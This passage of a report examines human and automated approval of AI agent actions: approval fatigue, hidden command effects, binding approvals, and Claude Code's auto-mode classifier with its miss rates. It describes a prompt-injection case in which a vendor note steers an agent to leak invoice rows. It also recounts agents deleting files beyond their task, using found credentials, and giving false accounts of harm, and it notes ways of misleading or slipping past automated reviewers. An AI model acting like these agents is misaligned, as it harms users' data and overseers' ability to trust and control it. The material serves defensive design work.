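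Both experiments planted far more than one item in a hundred. In Becker and colleagues' scattered version, the extra displays raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%. A company that plants one fault a day can measure vigilance but should not expect it to rise much. The kind of feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found that people were more biased against reporting rare targets when they learned the correct answer after every decision, probably because nearly every answer confirmed that there was nothing to find. Telling a reviewer after each approval that the payment was fine could have the same effect.

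### Habit and deadlines at work

Experiments leave out much of what makes people hurry at work. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default.

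Familiarity was the main reason people took less care. A third of the respondents had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. At that pace, that interviewee would get 360 requests an hour, six times as many as the payment reviewer with the lower threshold.

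Deadlines had a similar effect. An interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned only to test the result before releasing it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Time pressure alone could explain both cases, so a company that reduces the number of requests may still get careless approvals just before a deadline.

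Some of the inattention was selective. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Focusing limited attention on these requests is sensible, provided the prompt makes clear what the action will do.

The figures are self-reported by volunteers, many of whom were contacts of the researchers or members of online communities about AI agents. People may also be reluctant to admit that they approve requests without reading them, so the true share could be higher. The study is better evidence of why attention lapses than of how often it does. It also suggests that a long record of approvals is not proof of what a user wants, because the user may have been tired or busy.

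Poor approval can go unnoticed for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers may stop scrutinising requests well before a failure gets past them. They may also lose the skills to judge the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

It also recommends that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output. For example, a purchasing manager who is waiting for a delivery should not approve the supplier's invoice. Developers can rarely separate these roles, because the person answering the prompts is usually the one with the deadline, and waiting for a colleague to approve every command would take even longer.

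## Approval without the facts needed to judge

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can approve a harmful action if the request leaves out the facts needed to judge it. In the earlier fraud example, the reviewer approved every large payment because nothing on the screen showed that the supplier's account number had just changed. Similarly, OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of 27 June but wrongly let the test run continue.

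An approval request can show a command without showing its effect. The danger can also come from the steps before the command, or the facts can change after the reviewer approves.

### Commands that hide their effects

Coding agents usually ask for permission to run a command, but what the command does often depends on files that the permission prompt does not display. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. Similarly, if a project includes a malicious component, an ordinary build command can run that component's script, which can read the user's login keys.

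The study examined 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files from February 2024 to March 2026. Poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so at least six reports involved both. Approval fatigue explains much of the automatic approval, but people also have little reason to keep answering prompts that don't help them decide. Public reports aren't a representative sample, because people rarely report prompts that worked, so they are better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails.

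The same command can be safe in one project and destructive in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make`, which developers run to delete old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project defines what "clean" deletes. In one of their two projects, the command deletes only the build files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the command cannot tell which will happen.

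Their system, Caper, runs the command before anyone approves it:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, which is isolated from the network.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts.
3. It gives the approver a short report of these effects.
4. It keeps the result if the approver agrees, and otherwise restores the saved copy.

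The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A language model acted as the approver. When it read the whole conversation but had no report of the command's effects, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. In another version, a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it mentioned. This cut harm to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so the predictions made it cautious without helping it tell safe tasks from dangerous ones.

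Because the approver was a model, the test shows that a report of effects can contain enough information for a good decision, but not that people would use it well. Trial runs are also limited to actions that can be undone, such as changes to a folder, which excludes sending an email or a payment. A malicious program might detect the trial and delay its harmful actions until afterward.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes moving the review to the end. Its file system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes until the user has seen which files they would affect. It asks beforehand only about access to sensitive files, since reading a secret can't be undone. The user then makes one decision about a visible result instead of many about opaque commands. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted the user less.

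### Harmless steps that lead to a forbidden result

A reviewer who knows exactly what a step does can still wrongly approve it if it is harmful only because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An attacker's instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to put the raw rows from the invoices in a file named report.csv, and it then requests permission to send the auditor that file. A careful reviewer would probably approve the request, because the tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The auditor would then receive the data the user wanted to withhold.

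Most approval systems are poorly suited to catching this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 agent systems and found that most request approval for single commands or calls. A full log would contain the missing facts, but the reviewer would have to find the relevant steps and connect them.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes the connection for the reviewer. It has four parts:

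- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from an independent record and not from the agent's description
- a statement of the combined effect, here that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor
- links to the events that support the statement, with any gaps in the evidence marked as gaps

The screen does not label the action a violation. The reviewer has to compare the combined effect with the restriction and decide.

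A monitor produces the statement by tracking where each file came from. When the agent makes a file out of several others, the new file inherits the history of all of them, even if the agent copied only part of their contents. In a separate test with 120 actions that broke the user's rules, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to judge the other six. It raised five false alerts on 120 legitimate actions.

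Eighty of the violations depended on earlier steps. The monitor found 69 of these, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. Without that memory, software has the same difficulty as a person who sees one step at a time. The monitor also found fewer, 51 of the 80, when some records were missing. A reviewer who trusts the ledger would get no warning about the other 29.

To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them equally among four designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

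| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them measures the value of the ledger's arrangement. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the arrangement may have made no difference. Reviewers most need help with violations that depend on a chain of several steps, but they approved seven out of 30 of these with either screen.

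The volunteers using the ledger still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though these were far more common than they are in professional work, which made them easier to catch.

### Approvals that outlast the facts

An approval can be right when the reviewer gives it and wrong by the time the action happens. Suppose the reviewer approves an invoice payment at 10:00, and the payment system looks up the supplier's account number when it sends the money at 10:10. If a thief changes the record at 10:05, the money goes to an account the reviewer never saw. If a colleague pays the same invoice by hand at 10:05, the supplier gets the money twice.

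The action a harness carries out can also differ from the one the user approved. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Wang that describes this in coding agents. It could happen if the harness asks the user to approve one version of a command, then reads the command again before running it.

Many products also let a single approval cover later actions. In Mistral AI's agent product, Work, the "Always allow" option authorises a function for the rest of the session, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*. A user who chooses it while emailing a colleague may therefore get no prompt before a later email to a customer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for permission to replace one word in one file. The user could approve the edit and also stop further prompts about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly, which could let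 Codex edit quite different files without asking.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that saved approvals can let agents take harmful actions without asking the user again.

Reusable approvals save a lot of prompts. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that build agents, accepts them for routine operations but recommends limiting each one to a specific command, resource or form of input. For riskier operations, it recommends either disallowing reusable approvals or requiring confirmation again at set intervals. Requiring a new approval each time is safer for a large payment or a deletion.

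### Binding an approval to one action

The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* explains how software can tie an approval to one exact action. Its main principle is that a person should never approve a goal such as "fix grades and notify everyone", because the agent would work out the targets, values and recipients after the approval. The method has four steps when applied to the payment agent.

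1. **Fix the action.** The agent prepares the payment without sending it. The request contains the invoice, amount and account number, along with conditions that must still hold later, such as the invoice being unpaid.
2. **Approve that version.** The system calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any detail of the request changes. The approval contains this digest, the reviewer's identity, the time and a number that works only once.
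3. **Recheck at the commit point.** Just before the payment becomes final, the system calculates the digest again and checks the conditions against current records.
4. **Let the approval expire.** It lapses after one use or after a set time, which is 15 minutes in the lecture's example.

If a check fails, the system stops and prepares a new request. It also stops if no reviewer is available, so a missing response never counts as approval. After a successful action, it records what changed in the external system, because the agent's own report is not enough evidence.

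The digest and the conditions detect different changes. If someone replaces the account number in the request, the digest no longer matches. If a colleague has already paid the invoice, the digest still matches, but the condition that the invoice is unpaid fails. The lecture includes a similar exercise, in which a teacher approves the grades of 120 students and one score then changes. If the approval includes a digest of the score file, the system will detect the change and request approval again.

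Approval of a command should include digests of the command text and of every file the command will run. Otherwise, someone could rewrite setup.py after a person approves `python3 setup.py`, and the approval would still match the command.

The commit point may also come after the agent sends its request. In the earlier example, the bank held each payment for 20 minutes. A company that rechecked only on submission would miss anything that changed during the hold, and a 15-minute approval would expire before the money left. The company would have to check again near the end of the hold, with a valid approval, and cancel the payment if something had changed. Many outside services offer no such chance to cancel. Mistral AI tells users they can try to interrupt a running action, but should treat it as done once it has reached the external system.

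Expiry also has a drawback. If the company sends all its payments in one batch at the end of the day, approvals from the morning will have lapsed, so the reviewer must do the work just before the batch, probably in a hurry. A longer lifetime avoids this but makes the recheck more important. UT Austin gives 15 minutes as an example, and the right lifetime depends on how quickly the relevant facts change.

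Even a perfect recheck leaves a tiny gap before the action, as a revocation check does. The larger limitation is that binding ensures only that the system performs the action the reviewer approved. The request to send report.csv to the auditor could pass all these checks and still break the user's restriction.

### What an approver needs to see

An approval request should therefore give the reviewer enough facts to judge the action as well as identify it. For the fraudulent payment, the request might contain the following.

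| Fact | Question it answers | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | What will change? | $18,000 leaves the company |
| Resource | What will the agent use or alter? | The main bank account and one unpaid invoice |
| Destination | Who will receive the money or data? | An account that replaced the supplier's usual one yesterday |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo it, and until when? | The company can cancel for 20 minutes |
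| Reason | Why does the agent propose it? | The invoice matches a purchase order |
| Alternatives | What else could happen? | Hold the payment and telephone the supplier |

The destination account would reveal this fraud, but only because the request shows both the old account and the new one. A reviewer who saw only the new account number would be unlikely to remember the previous one.

Published advice makes many of the same points. Mistral AI tells users to verify the recipients, content and destination before continuing. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, without making them read raw logs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary, a colour showing whether the action is reversible, and a clear indication on the screen that the agent will wait if nobody answers.

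Listing an alternative makes it easier for the reviewer to refuse an action. If "hold and telephone the supplier" is a button beside "approve", the safer choice takes one click. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests letting the reviewer modify an action before approving it. The modified action is a new version, so it needs its own digest, and another check if the change affects the conditions.

The agent should not be the only source of these facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined how agents reacted in the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks it collected. In cases where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time. The system that will carry out the action should supply the effect, resource and destination. The agent may have to supply the reason, which the screen should label as the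 agent's explanation.

### The cost of showing more

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took about twice as long with the ledger as with the short description. They also found the ledger harder work, with scores of 43.0 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the short description.

A rough calculation helps show when the ledger is worth using. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and reviewers perform as the volunteers did. With the short description, they would approve five or six of the harmful requests and refuse about 83 of the 990 legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would approve two or three harmful requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. The ledger would therefore prevent about three more harmful actions, but it would add about 58 mistaken refusals and, if each decision took the median time, 4.7 hours of reviewing.

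That is worthwhile if each harmful action is a large payment to a thief, but not if it is a bad edit to a test file. Real reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of such rare faults with either screen, which would change the totals. The calculation still supports reserving detailed requests for high-impact actions. A reviewer who received one request a minute would have time for the 33 seconds the ledger takes. The software developer who had to click something every ten seconds would not have had time for even the short description.

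Adding facts does not always improve decisions. In Wu and colleagues' test, 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm when the model saw only the command and its effects, compared with 7.8% when it also read the whole conversation. People may react differently, but they were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log that contained the same facts. A sensible approval request would show the six facts on one screen and link to the supporting records.

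Long explanations are especially unlikely to be a good use of the reviewer's time. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. An approval screen should therefore make checking easy. For a payment, showing the invoice beside the request is more useful than a paragraph about why the agent considers the invoice valid. Even then, the reviewer must know enough to recognise a problem. In Yan's study, non-experts approved a good deal of overreach even though they reviewed every action.

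### Writing down a judgement first

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, questions whether better information is enough. People who see a machine's recommendation before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it, and a clear explanation can make them trust a wrong answer more. The paper suggests that reviewers record their own view or decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the screen could also show a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?"

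In the payment example, the reviewer would first see the invoice and the supplier's last few payments and write down which account should receive the money, before seeing the agent's proposal. The two account numbers would differ, giving the reviewer a reason to call the supplier. This would work only if the thief had not altered the records the reviewer used.

*AI Watchdog* is a position paper and does not test its proposal. The research it cites is mixed. Making people commit to a judgement, or delaying the AI's recommendation, has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But three similar measures failed to reduce bias in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

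*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), led by a different Ghosh, comes closer to the suggested question about assumptions. In the experiment, 214 people received five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final assessment, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, some had to do both, and the rest only had to click "Proceed".

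The people who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often. The difference was statistically significant compared with the group that considered a changed step, but not compared with the group that had no question and just clicked "Proceed". In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for the assumptions group as for the group with no question. The experiment is therefore weak support for the proposal. It also tested only the question, since all the participants saw the AI's work before they gave any opinion.

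Participants rated the question about a changed step as more helpful, even though it produced worse results. A company should therefore not choose such a measure by asking its reviewers which one they like, or drop one just because they dislike it, though Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that people may prefer systems that demand less of them.

Habit is likely to be a bigger obstacle. A reviewer who must give a reason 60 times an hour will probably start typing the same few words. Recording a judgement first also requires reviewers to form one without the agent's help. Someone in accounts can work out which account to pay, but a person facing an unfamiliar command may have no view to record.

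The proposal therefore seems most promising for a small number of high-impact actions where the reviewer can find the correct answer independently. With 12 large payments an hour and five minutes for each, the invented company would have time to try it. It could plant the same altered bank details in payments given to reviewers who record a judgement first and to reviewers who do not, then compare how many each group catches.

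## Standing rules and automated reviewers in place of repeated approval

Careful approval takes minutes, so people have time to give it to only a few of an agent's actions. For the rest, an organisation can use standing rules or an automated reviewer to ask people less often. A standing rule sets in advance whether the agent may always take a class of actions (allow), must wait for a person each time (ask) or may not take them at all (never). An automated reviewer assesses each action as it comes. For example, the invented payment company could write a rule that allows any payment under $500 to a supplier it has paid before. An automated reviewer would instead check whether each payment fitted the agent's task.

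A standing rule is fast and consistent, but whoever writes it has to foresee the cases it will cover. An automated reviewer can handle unforeseen cases, though nobody can be sure beforehand what it will decide.

### Rules that allow too much

People who are tired of approval requests tend to write very broad rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff similarly allowed every command beginning with "python".

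Narrow rules have a different weakness. They usually match the text of a command, so they can miss the same operation written another way. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, does not catch `git -C <dir> push`. A narrow "allow" rule can also permit a destructive option that whoever wrote it did not think of.

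### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's automated reviewer is part of a setting called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the setting as a research preview on 24 March, and Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers, and customers using Claude through Anthropic's API or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, still had to switch it on.

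According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, by late November current versions started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan and cloud. Manual mode is still the starting mode for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for unattended runs, in which a script starts the agent and nobody is there to answer.

Auto mode handles most actions in this order:

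1. **Standing rules.** Claude Code applies the user's allow, ask and never rules. It ignores "allow" rules as broad as the Python ones, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. **Exempt actions.** Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without review, with a few exceptions.
3. **Quick check.** A classifier, which is a second Claude model, gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else. Its instructions are to block if in doubt.
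4. **Slower check.** If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.
5. **Another attempt.** If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to do the job.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to influence it into a bad decision. It also does not receive what the tools return, so hostile text on a web page cannot reach it that way. Anthropic accepts the drawback that if the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

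The default block rules cover four kinds of behaviour: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The third kind includes searching for stray credentials after an error, which is similar to what the PocketOS agent did when it used a token it had found.

A user can lift most blocks by naming the exact action. "Force-push this branch" permits the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. No wording lifts the block on sending secrets or private code outside. Users can also add limits in a message, such as not publishing anything until they have looked at it. The classifier enforces such a limit only while the message remains in the conversation. Compaction can remove the message, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction to wait, so Anthropic recommends a "never"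 rule for any limit that needs a firm guarantee.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. When Anthropic first described auto mode, an unattended run ended at that point because there was no user to ask. Now the action stays blocked, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a false alarm from ending a long job, but it also gives a persistent agent more chances to find a way around the block.

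### Missed and wrongly blocked actions

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a force-push.

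The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on the kind of danger. It was 11% for the obviously dangerous commands that Anthropic also showed to human testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and the miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

Vague requests gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were easy to overstep, such as cancelling old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to colleagues. The agent attempted 142 changes that the user had not authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). Auto mode also blocked 19.8% of the authorised changes.

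Of those 115 changes, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. For instance, when the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent edited the list of files instead. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes it did review. Ji and colleagues point out that their cases were deliberately difficult and do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They tested a version from the spring, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier but still exempts project files.

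Auto mode also struggles when a command's effects are hidden. In their tests of Caper, which runs a command in isolation before anyone approves it, Wu and colleagues included auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier. Of the 102 tasks with a secretly destructive tool, 62.7% ended in harm. The figure fell to 6.9% when the same model received a report of what each command had done, so stricter instructions would have helped less than this information did.

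The developer Willison (2026) gives a similar example, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files using a second package, which steals data. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but doubts that any version could stop this attack, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. One of those results, from the testing company Trajectory Labs, is that none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result.

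OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable reviewer, but it judges only actions that would reach outside the agent's isolated workspace. Of a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found another approach in four of those cases, so only three interrupted the user. In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

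### Yan's comparison of three designs

These studies mostly concern software developers. Yan's experiment of August 2026 tested 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry. They spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach:

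- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 of travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 airport lounge pass
- reading private messages

Everyone saw the same plain descriptions, but each person used one of three designs. In one, the person approved or refused every action. In another, a model had judged the actions in advance, letting eight go ahead and sending ten to the person, including all seven overreach actions. In the third, before the day began, people chose allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

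| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the saving in total time could have been due to chance.

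Most of the rules still left the decision to the person. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 245 overreach actions proposed to this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 went to the person, who approved 133, so 148 overreach actions went ahead in total.

The weak point was therefore the approvals. People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about, while people asked to review every action approved 40.3%. If people with standing rules had also approved 40.3%, about 95 overreach actions would have gone ahead instead of 148. The rules would then have blocked 61% of overreach, slightly more than reviewing every action did.

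### What the experiment can show about cause

Yan's experiment compares complete designs, so it cannot show which part of the rules design made people more willing to approve, or why. The groups differed both in what they decided beforehand and in how many requests they saw. People who had just written rules may have felt the system was already protecting them. They may also have assumed that a request that reached them under their own rule was legitimate.

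Some of the difference in approval rates could come from who was asked. People who chose "never" for spending got no request about the lounge pass, so those who did get one may have been more permissive to begin with. But this cannot explain the whole difference. Of the 35 people with rules, 19 approved the lounge pass by hand. That is 54% even if everyone who wasn't asked would have refused, compared with 32% of the people asked to approve each action.

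Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, without random assignment. These later recruits do not explain the result either, because among the people assigned at random the rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than approving each action.

A further difficulty is that Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the person wanted it. Everyone in the rules group who was asked about the call to the airport approved it, perhaps because they found it helpful. But people in that group also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions for which they had answered "never" when asked, before the simulated day, how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions.

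No real money or data was at risk, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be at home. The four categories were also so broad that a "never" rule on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one particular person. This would help if the person had thought about each approval, but if they had approved out of habit, the rule would make those approvals permanent.

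A real product would also need software to decide which rule covers each tool. Yan tested a model on this separately. Under a "never" rule, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. So a rule written in everyday language can also depend on a model's judgement.

### Why Yan's results look different from Anthropic's

Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people asked to approve every action did slightly better than people with a model's help, mainly because Yan's model could not block anything itself. It sent all seven overreach actions to people, who approved 46.1% of them. If it had blocked every action it sent to people, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.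 Both studies therefore suggest that the model was better than the people at identifying actions that needed stopping.

The people in Yan's study still did far better than Anthropic's testers. The short session, frequent overreach and plain descriptions probably helped. The dangers also differed. Hardly anyone would knowingly approve a command that destroys their files, but a reasonable person might want travel insurance. Anthropic's test therefore mostly measures whether people notice a danger, while Yan's partly measures whether they object to it. Anthropic's result is more relevant to a company whose engineers approve commands all day. For a company that offers an assistant to the public, Yan's study suggests that a cautious-looking "ask" rule may give little protection.

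### The case for automated review

An automated reviewer is quick, and its attention does not decline over a long session. Wu and colleagues' reviewer typically took about three seconds per command. If ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, the error rates for both checks imply that auto mode would stop about eight of them and block 40 harmless actions. People as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop one or two of the harmful ones.

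The realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is often no review at all. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent interruptions drive people to switch off the restrictions or write sweeping rules, and the figures on Python rules support this. They also see value in separating the reviewer from the agent doing the task. The main agent's training rewards it for completing the task, so it may treat a refusal as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

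Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to end processes in about 2,000 groups of running programs and also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a tired engineer might have approved them.

### The case against it

Automated reviewers can miss a lot, as the tests with vague requests and hidden effects showed, and people who read carefully can do better in some settings. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a model that checked a restaurant-ordering agent's conversations with people who read every transcript. In one batch, the model found two of the nine recurring problems that the people identified. In another batch of 100 rounds, it reported no failures, while the people confirmed 23 separate defects. This model checked quality and did not control permissions, but the comparison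 shows that an automated reviewer can report no failures when there are many.

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance would give 33% on a question with four options.

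Claude Code normally has one Claude model review another, so shared errors are a real concern. The size of the risk is unclear because these tests were mostly multiple-choice, and the reviewer in auto mode has different instructions and sees less than the agent does. A company could reduce the risk by using a reviewer from another developer, but accurate models from different developers also share errors.

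Attackers can also target the automated reviewer. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the company's reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer offers little protection against an agent that hides its intentions, because the agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the isolated workspace.

Responsibility is also less clear than with human approval, where the record shows who approved the action. In auto mode, Anthropic writes the default rules, an administrator may change them, the user makes the request and a model decides. The user may not have chosen auto mode, since it is now the default. OpenAI's security guide puts responsibility for the outcome on the person or organisation that deployed the agent. This is workable, but it makes the organisation answerable for decisions by a model that its supplier can change. The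 organisation should at least name an owner for each agent and record every decision and which version of the reviewer made it.

### Actions that must not depend on a reviewer

The case for automated review seems stronger for most routine work, because people check such work badly or not at all. It is much weaker for an action that could ruin the company. OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a model that recommends referring a decision to a person. It says never to rely on advisory checks alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

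Auto mode can block an action as well as give advice, but its decision is still a model's judgement, so the same caution applies. Anthropic tells administrators to use a central "never" rule for actions that must never run. Users cannot override this rule, and Claude Code applies it before consulting the classifier.

Even such a rule may miss a command written in an unexpected form. The control is therefore safest in the system that would carry out the action. The payment system could refuse any new supplier account until someone in the accounts department confirms it, however the agent words the request and whether or not the reviewer approves it. In the PocketOS case, a token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented the loss even if every reviewer had approved the command.

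## Limits that hold when nobody intervenes in time

A limit built into the system that carries out an action still works when the reviewer is tired and the stop order comes late. For some actions, only such a limit can work, because the agent finishes before anyone can react.

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data, working only on copies. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that these pointed to the live files, so when the agent cleared out the test folder, it followed them and deleted 48,218 of those too. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, this took less than two minutes, at about 470 files a second. Stopping the agent after one minute would have been too late to save about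 28,000 files. The only source is the developer's Reddit post, since deleted, but the mechanism is plausible.

The agent was instructed to leave the originals alone, but no technical control enforced this. If it had run under an account that could read the live files but not delete them, Windows would have blocked the deletions. The table lists this kind of limit and five others. Each reduces the maximum completed effect, the worst an agent can do before the next independent decision.

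| Limit | Where to enforce it | What it stops | What it costs | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority for one task | The credential's issuer and the system that accepts it | Overreach into other systems | More credentials to manage, and tasks that stall | Mistakes within the task |
| Separate authority to delete | The provider's permission system | Deletion by an agent that only needs to write | Somebody else has to clear up | Overwriting good data with bad |
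| Cap on number or value | The system that pays, sends or deletes | Repeated or very large actions | Legitimate work stops on busy days | One bad action below the cap |
| Cancellable delay | The last system before the commit point | Harm that somebody notices in time | Every effect comes later | Harm that nobody notices |
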